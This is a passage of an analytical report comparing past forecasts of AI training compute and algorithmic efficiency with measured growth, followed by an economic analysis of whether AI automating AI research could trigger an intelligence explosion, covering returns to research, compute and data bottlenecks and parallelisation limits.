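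Epoch AI also estimated how large a run each limit would allow in 2030:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays between chips | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Electricity was the tightest constraint. Epoch AI began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts if it used the same chips and also lasted 72 days. Epoch AI divided this by 4 for more efficient chips, by 2 for the move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and by 3 for extending training to about seven months, which leaves about 6 gigawatts. Completing the same run in three months would need more than 13 gigawatts.

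On the supply side, Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. The 30-gigawatt total now looks too low. The projection started from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023 and grew 47% a year, which implies about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The world's AI chips were drawing about 18 gigawatts by then, so the projection was too slow even if only half of that was in the United States. This error is partly offset by the largest company's assumed share, which looks too high because OpenAI had only 10–15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025.

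If the largest training run grew 2.5× a year from July 2025, it would be about 5×10^28 FLOP in mid-2030 and reach 2×10^29 in early 2032. With the growth rate halved, training runs would therefore still reach the forecast size, but one to two years late. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a later study commissioned by Google DeepMind, also forecasts that scaling will continue through 2030.

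### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the funder Open Philanthropy, was the best-known AI forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

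Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's effective compute grew 3.6× a year, of which efficiency contributed only about 1.3×, so raw compute must have contributed about 2.8×. The later figures are 3.0× for efficiency and 3.6× for raw compute, or 10.7× in total. (This figure for raw compute is lower than Epoch AI's current 5×, so the comparison is, if anything, kind to Cotra.)

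Growth of 3.6× a year compounds to about 600-fold over five years, and growth of 10.7× a year to about 140,000-fold. Efficiency accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well.

Cotra's efficiency rate came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying photographs halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because AlexNet's task was easy and had little room left for improvement. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the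 model.

Cotra's assumed rate of efficiency growth was far too low if the true rate is 3× a year, but only slightly too low if it is about 1.6×, as the experiments at a fixed small scale found. By every estimate, raw compute has grown faster than she assumed.

Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which added the effect of AI on research, gave a median of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Recalculated with Epoch AI's growth rates, the same model gives 2030. Cotra's model had given dates that early a probability of less than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's model for treating rates such as efficiency growth as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made the results look more certain than they were.

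### The sceptical superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, about AI and other risks. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their median answers into Cotra's model. About 30 superforecasters had answered each relevant question.

The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Their answers for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, or grow 1.09× a year, whereas the cost of frontier runs has grown 3.5× a year. The implied cost for 2050 is about $300 million. A run of Grok 4's size costs about $500 million, so a developer passed that figure in 2025.

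Hadshar found that the $35 million forecast was already wrong in 2023, less than a year after the tournament closed. Many of the superforecasters had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Cotra had worked backwards from what a company might pay for a very valuable system and forecast $1 billion for 2025, which was about twice the cost of Grok 4 but much closer than $35 million.

The sceptics forecast efficiency gains more accurately than Cotra, expecting the compute needed for image recognition to halve every 1.6 years (a gain of 1.5× a year), but this made little difference to the outcome. Their inputs moved the median date for transformative AI in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090, and Hadshar attributes most of the change to chip prices and, above all, spending. Spending was also the rate the sceptics got most wrong. They themselves gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070,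 while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%.

### Half an order of magnitude from each

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Together, they would increase effective compute about tenfold a year. His efficiency rate is almost the same as the central estimate of 3×.

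He assumed that compute would grow 3.2× a year, which was below the trend at the time. The largest known training run was at first above the level this rate implies, then below it. Growth at this rate from GPT-4's roughly 2×10^25 FLOP in March 2023 gives 3×10^26 FLOP in July 2025, when Grok 4 used 5×10^26. By September 2026 it gives 1.1×10^27, twice the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) divides the growth differently. It multiplies 2.6× growth in spending by a 1.35× gain from cheaper compute to get 3.5× more compute a year, leaving out longer training runs because they can't keep getting longer. It assumes efficiency grows 4.5× a year, since reinforcement learning and better data improve useful skills more than they reduce loss. Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth gives a total of 16× a year.

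The efficiency figure is the author's best guess from "eyeballing" gains, and the available evidence can't confirm it. The combined growth rate fits the recent rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but so would a split of 5× from compute and 3× from efficiency. The scores don't show how much comes from each source, which matters once one of the two rates changes.

### AI 2027: more chips than expected, smaller runs

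*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI systems take over AI research within three years. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the total computing power of the world's AI chips to grow 2.25× a year, with performance per chip growing 1.35× and the number of chips 1.65×. He also expected the leading company's share to rise, so its compute would grow 3.4× a year.

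The assumed growth rates have turned out slightly too low. Dean expected the stock to roughly double, from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, it roughly tripled, from about 6.7 million to about 20 million. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will reach 53 million at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025.

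Dean's forecasts of compute spending were close. He expected the leading company to spend $16 billion in 2025, which is what OpenAI reportedly spent, and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

Dean's record on predicting supply limits is mixed. He correctly named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks of 2025. He thought a shortage of logic wafers before the end of 2027 was very unlikely, partly because TSMC's lines sometimes ran at 70% of capacity, but the 3-nanometre lines were full by the end of 2025.

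The largest error is in the training runs:

| Model in the scenario | Training ends | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest known run at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 10^27 | Below 5×10^26 |
| Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4×10^27 | 5×10^26 |
| Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2×10^28 | – |

In AI 2027, training compute grows 5.1× a year from Agent-0 to Agent-2, in line with the historical trend. But the starting level is too high, because Dean assumed that the leading company would spend about 40% of its compute on training runs. At that share, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could support about 8×10^27 FLOP of training a year, 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Enough hardware existed to train Agent-1, but as far as is publicly known, no company used it for a single run of that size.

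The AI Futures Project has since revised its expectations. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the group's unpublished work, says growth in the world's AI compute has slowed from 3.4× a year to about 2.2× and will fall to 1.25× by 2031. It attributes this mainly to a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If the yearly growth factor falls by the same percentage each year from 2026, the stock will grow about 9-fold in the five years to 2031, compared with 52-fold at a constant 2.2×. The starting rate looks low given that the stock tripled in 2025, but a slowdown is plausible.

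The group's later model forecasts time horizons instead of following a fixed scenario. One of its authors used a median of 5.5 months for the current doubling time, compared with METR's recent figure of about 4 months. The longer estimate allows for the chance that the recent acceleration is temporary.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, written before that model came out, assumed yearly gains of 1.7× from software, 1.3× from hardware and 2.8× from investment. It also assumed that investment growth temporarily rose to 10× per year after ChatGPT. It argued that GPT-5 might need 250,000 GPUs and 250 megawatts, and that another tenfold increase, to 2.5 gigawatts, would have to wait for new infrastructure.

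The compute used in the largest known training run did stop growing at about that point. OpenAI's shift to post-training is a likelier explanation than a lack of infrastructure, since Colossus 2 alone now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI expected growth to resume, but allowed that a shortage of good text and of practice tasks for reinforcement learning might limit it.

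*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* places the slowdown later, and its forecast can't be tested yet. It forecasts only 11 times as much pretraining compute in 2031 as in 2028, or 2.2× a year, and a growing shortage of training data. It roughly estimates that improvement over those three years would be about two-thirds of that from 2026 to 2028, which is less than half the yearly pace.

### Assumed and measured rates

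| Forecast | Assumed yearly rates | Measured to late 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute 2.8×, efficiency 1.3× | 5× and about 3× | Too slow, mostly on efficiency |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Spending 1.09×, efficiency 1.5× | 3.5× and about 3× | Far too slow on spending |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Compute 3.2×, efficiency 3.2× | 5× and about 3× | Close on efficiency; largest known run now behind |
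| Epoch AI, 2024 | Compute 4× | 5×, but no larger known run since July 2025 | Possible if growth resumes soon |
| Dean, 2025: world's chips | Stock 2.25× | 3× in 2025 | Slightly too slow |
| Dean, 2025: largest run | 5.1×, from 10^27 FLOP in May 2025 | 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 | Too large from the start |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | Compute 3.5×, efficiency 4.5× | 5× and about 3× | Total fits the index; division unknown |
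| *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* | Slower growth after GPT-5 | Largest known run flat | Right on timing, doubtful on the cause |
| Europe 2031 | Stock 2.2×, falling to 1.25× by 2031 | 3× in 2025; chip sales 2.5× | Start looks low; too early for the rest |

Even allowing for uncertainty in the measured rates, the forecasters who looked furthest ahead underestimated growth, especially in spending and efficiency, while those who expected one enormous training run after another overestimated it.

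### Four years of compounding

The table shows how slower growth would change a forecast that runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Its last column uses the Llama exchange rates of 8 to 15 index points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute after four years | Years to reach 50,000× | Index points gained in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
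| 5× | 3× | 50,000× | 4.0 | 38–71 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 3,200× | 5.4 | 28–53 |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 200× | 8.2 | 18–35 |

Halving the growth factor for compute divides the result by 2^4, or 16. Halving the factor for efficiency divides it by 16 again.

The slowest case still brings a 200-fold increase, but it takes more than twice as long to reach the same level. Someone who planned for the first row would expect the 2030 model about four years too early. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the index would rise 56 points in four years, slightly above the range for the second row and far above the range for the third.

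### Why compute and efficiency don't vary independently

A forecaster might treat the growth rates of compute and efficiency as independent. Suppose compute grows either 5× or 2.5× a year and efficiency either 3× or 1.5×, each with equal probability. If the rates are independent, their combined growth over four years has a 25% chance of being about 50,000×, a 50% chance of 3,200× and a 25% chance of 200×. If they always rise and fall together, the highest and lowest outcomes each have a 50% chance. Assuming independence when the rates move together therefore makes the future look more predictable than it is.

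Compute growth and efficiency gains are likely to speed up or slow down together. Some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, and researchers need chips to test new methods. Both also depend on investment, so a fall in funding would slow both chip purchases and research. If AI begins to do more of the research, more compute would also provide more research labour.

Redwood Research expects a lag of perhaps two to three years between a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in AI progress, so a forecast for next year needs less correction than one for 2030. It also says that faster progress in methods can reduce the compute used in training runs, because it gives developers a reason to shorten them.

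Errors in measuring compute and efficiency are also linked, because efficiency is estimated as the progress that compute doesn't explain. If effective compute has grown 15× a year, and training compute accounts for 3× of that rather than 5×, then efficiency must have grown 5× rather than 3×. A forecaster who combines the highest published estimate of each is therefore using two figures that can't both be true.

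### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count a gain twice because the published trends overlap. The 5× annual growth in training compute already includes the effects of faster chips and longer runs. Multiplying it by the 1.49× annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives 7.5× a year, which makes the forecast almost five times too high after four years. Redwood Research lists better utilisation and shorter number formats among improvements in algorithms, so a forecaster who uses its efficiency rate has to leave both out of the hardware estimate.

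Extrapolating a one-time jump produces a larger error. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT. Three more years at that pace would have meant 216-fold growth, whereas 2.5× a year gives 16-fold. Extrapolating past growth in the length of training runs is the same mistake, though the error builds more slowly.

Confusing peak speed with achieved speed usually inflates the level of a forecast. Dean estimates that 100,000 H100s running for four months deliver about 3×10^26 FLOP. At peak speed they would deliver 10^27 in 16-bit or 2×10^27 in 8-bit. A forecaster who measures today's run by achieved speed and a future run by 8-bit peak speed therefore adds an about sevenfold increase that comes only from the change in measure.

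The last common mistake is to assume that one training run could use all the world's AI chips. If sales stay on trend, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will total about 53 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 1.6×10^29 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as the run Epoch AI forecast for 2030. But a developer that has 12% of those chips and devotes a quarter of them to one run would get about 5×10^27 FLOP. The largest run would reach about that size in December 2026 if training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

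## Whether AI can speed up its own hardware and software progress

The growth rates in earlier sections come from research that people did with limited help from AI. If AI systems take over this research and do it faster, forecasts that extend those rates will be too low. AI could also find ways around some of the limits on chips, data and training runs. Scenarios such as AI 2027 depend on this feedback, in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. The strength of the feedback depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much research time is spent waiting for experiments and factories.

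### Three loops with different delays

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought distinguished three feedback loops by what AI improves.

| Loop | What AI improves | Physical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and code for existing chips | Almost none for code, about three months for a large training run |
| Chip design | The chips that existing factories make | Months of manufacturing and installation after the design is finished |
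| Chip production | The number of factories and machines that make chips | Two to four years to build a factory |

AI could shorten the two to three years that engineers now spend designing a chip, but a factory would still have to manufacture it. Software doesn't need to be manufactured, and Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost immediately.

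Software has also improved faster than chips, so speeding it up has a larger effect. Suppose AI doubled the pace of progress in both, which would square their yearly growth factors. Chip speed per dollar would grow 1.69× a year instead of 1.3×, and software efficiency would grow 9× a year instead of 3×. Compared with progress without AI's help, after five years a fixed budget would buy 3.7 times as much compute, and software efficiency would be 243 times as high.

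Most of the debate therefore concerns the software loop. Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The software version would happen without any growth in the number of chips.

### Returns to research

Whether the software loop speeds up or dies down depends on the returns to research, usually written r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

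Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder and takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

With r = 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much research, which twice as many researchers finish in 79% of the time. If the first doubling takes eight months, as in the historical trend, the next two take 6.3 and 5.0 months. With r = 0.83, the next doubling takes 2.3 times as much research, so even twice as many researchers take longer to finish it. The doublings then take 8, 9.2 and 10.6 months, and progress keeps slowing.

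| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.3× | 1.15× | 13.7 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0× | 1.00× | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8× | 0.89× | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6× | 0.79× | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 1.4× | 0.72× | 2.3 years |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gets its most reliable figure from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate the gain from each improvement. It finds an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, using the number of tests the developers ran to measure research effort. The median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and linear programming, are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate and none differs significantly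 from 1. For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.3.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the analysis for three fields of AI, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a type of connection between layers that came from computer vision.

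Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. In the simple model above, r = 1.5 gives that result only if the first doubling takes about four months instead of eight. The forecast therefore also depends on research already moving faster than the historical trend when automation is complete.

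### What AI has contributed so far

AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that its discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1%. If efficiency grows 3× a year, that equals about three days of normal progress. Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve a circuit for its TPUs and the scheduling of work in its data centres, so AI has begun to contribute to chip design as well as software.

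AI systems have since taken over much more of the routine work. At Anthropic, their share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 the systems did 1% of research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August the figure was 26%. Epoch AI studied contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Contributors merged code that represented a very high level of effort on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

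Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. AI is likely to help most where a program can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster on a chip, and those gains have a low limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of chip code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast.

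Any part of the work that AI can't improve also limits the total gain. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute for training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of the original, and another tenfold improvement to the same process lowers it only to 50.5%. AI could therefore cause a burst of rapid progress that ends when researchers have used up the easy improvements.

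### How close current AI is to the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research about 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

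The estimate assumes that doubling efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a doubling makes research 1.5 times as productive (1.09^4.5). If each point raises it by 15%, a doubling makes research 1.9 times as productive, which is roughly what the next doubling requires if r is slightly above 1. The threshold depends heavily on how many points a doubling adds. At the 8 points per tenfold increase found across the Llama 3.1 models, research productivity would have to rise by about 28% per point.

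The 9% figure is also rough, because people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures measure different things, but the trend is upwards. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's contribution grew, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than that average.

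### Experiments need chips

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and on a fixed stock of chips they can't run more large experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight:

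research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

By this formula, research effort grew about 3.2× a year. If efficiency grew 3× a year over the same period, r is about 0.95 (log 3 ÷ log 3.2). But doubling labour without adding compute multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. With a fixed stock of chips, the effective r is therefore a third as large. The table applies the same calculation to other rates of efficiency growth.

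| Efficiency growth per year | r if compute and labour both grow | Effective r on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Efficiency would have to grow about 32× a year for the effective r to reach 1. If the formula holds, this is a strong argument against a software explosion, but Ho and Whitfill offer the formula only as a baseline. Nobody knows whether compute would still have two-thirds of the weight if a company suddenly had a million times as many researchers.

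Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. They used data on wages, staff, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. An elasticity above 1 means that skilled researchers can make up for a lack of chips, while a value below 1 means that the lack of chips eventually stops them.

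If researchers need raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes a software explosion possible. If they need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute became cheaper per unit, but the largest runs grew so much that experiments near their size became more expensive.

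Both results are based on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

AI might also reduce the need for large experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth its size, the same chips can test a thousand ideas instead of one. Even if research needs both labour and compute, labour may be scarcer today, because OpenAI's compute has grown faster than its staff. Extra AI researchers would then help considerably until compute became the limit. A large one-time speed-up is therefore better supported than progress that keeps accelerating.

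### Gains that need larger training runs

Limited compute could also hold back software progress, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. If a company's stock of chips were fixed, those savings would stop growing, however many AI researchers it had.

Forethought concedes that progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute. This would halve r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, which would rule out a software explosion. The experiments at a fixed small scale imply a slightly larger reduction, since growth of 1.6× a year is 43% as fast as 3× on a logarithmic scale.

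Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that existing models of a software explosion ignore this effect. He also believes they underestimate past efficiency growth, which would make r larger. He leans towards thinking compute is a strong bottleneck, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year.

AI researchers could still get around the problem by finding methods that scale better than the transformer, or many smaller improvements that work at any size. Ho suspects both are hard, because people would otherwise have found them already. Better data is more promising, because gains from data may depend less on larger runs.

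### Dividing research among millions of workers

According to Chan and colleagues, a leading developer has enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. In the model of returns to research, any number of workers can contribute at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is unrealistic. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

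Many steps also have to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one improvement before they can plan the next. The same is true of training. If each doubling of efficiency required a new three-month training run, efficiency could double at most four times a year, a 16× gain. That would still be much faster than 3× a year, but a larger workforce wouldn't raise that limit.

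At any time, then, there is a limit to how many researchers can work together usefully. Better tools raise this limit. The question is whether they raise it fast enough to keep up with the growing number of AI researchers. With r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 59% more research than the last but also doubles the number of AI researchers:

| Growth in the number who can work usefully, per doubling of efficiency | Result with r = 1.5 |
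|---|---|
| 100% or more | Progress accelerates as in the simple model |
| Between 59% and 100% | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 59% | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| Less than 59% | Progress slows |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. Trammell expects automation to bring a large initial jump, because copies of an AI system can share code, results and context without years of training. AI systems can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Developers could train the copies to think less alike.

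Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. The argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of progress at almost unlimited speed, but we can't tell from it whether the limit would apply at ten thousand AI researchers or ten billion.

### A shortage of data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers how data could slow the software loop. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what people know, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which takes more thought and compute.

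AI models may struggle to understand new methods that AI invents. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. AI could write its own, but current models need far more examples than people do, and they often learn less well from text written by AI.

Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made an explosion take more than twice as long. It reasons that they would slow every step by about the same proportion. If doublings would otherwise take 8, 6.3 and 5.0 months and a shortage of data makes each 50% longer, they take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months, so each is still shorter than the one before.

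This works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. If it grew by 26% with every doubling, it would completely cancel the acceleration in this example. Forethought gives plausible reasons to think it won't grow like this, including AI learning to need fewer examples, but little direct evidence. It also acknowledges that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose their next experiment.

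Even a successful software loop might improve only some abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes skills that help AI research from skills useful in the wider economy, and shows that the first could accelerate without the second. Forethought replies that AI could discover better ways of learning and apply them elsewhere, as researchers did when they used the transformer for images and sound. It calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, though Forethought expects most to agree because of competition.

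### Adding chips and money to the loop

The objections about compute are weaker if the number of chips also grows. Better AI brings in revenue that developers can spend on more chips for training and experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops together. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research while automating just 5% of research in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years.

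In the simulation, software progress doesn't have to overcome every limit alone. But only two or three rounds of factory construction fit into six years. The combined loop is a reason to expect compute growth to last longer, but it is weaker evidence for a sudden jump.

### Observations that would tell the sides apart

Much of the disagreement comes from a lack of measurements that companies could make. The table lists results that would favour one side or the other.

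| Measurement | Result that favours acceleration | Result that favours a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth while training and research compute stay constant | About as fast as before | Much slower |
| Research teams with randomly assigned compute budgets | Teams with little compute find nearly as many improvements | Teams with little compute find far fewer |
| Methods discovered in small runs | Most also work in large runs | Most fail or help less |
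| Growing numbers of AI agents working on one problem for a fixed time | Progress keeps rising with more agents | Agents mostly repeat one another's work |
| Research productivity gained per point on Epoch AI's index | Rises above about 15% | Stays near 9% |

Ho and Whitfill propose the test with random budgets. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of agents try to train a small language model more efficiently, similar to public speed contests. Fixing the time separates the difficulty of working together from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Outsiders can afford such tests with small models, but only a leading developer can check whether the methods work in its largest runs.

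Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on AI labour spending. As an easier substitute, it suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. If doubling staff alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would be a weak bottleneck.
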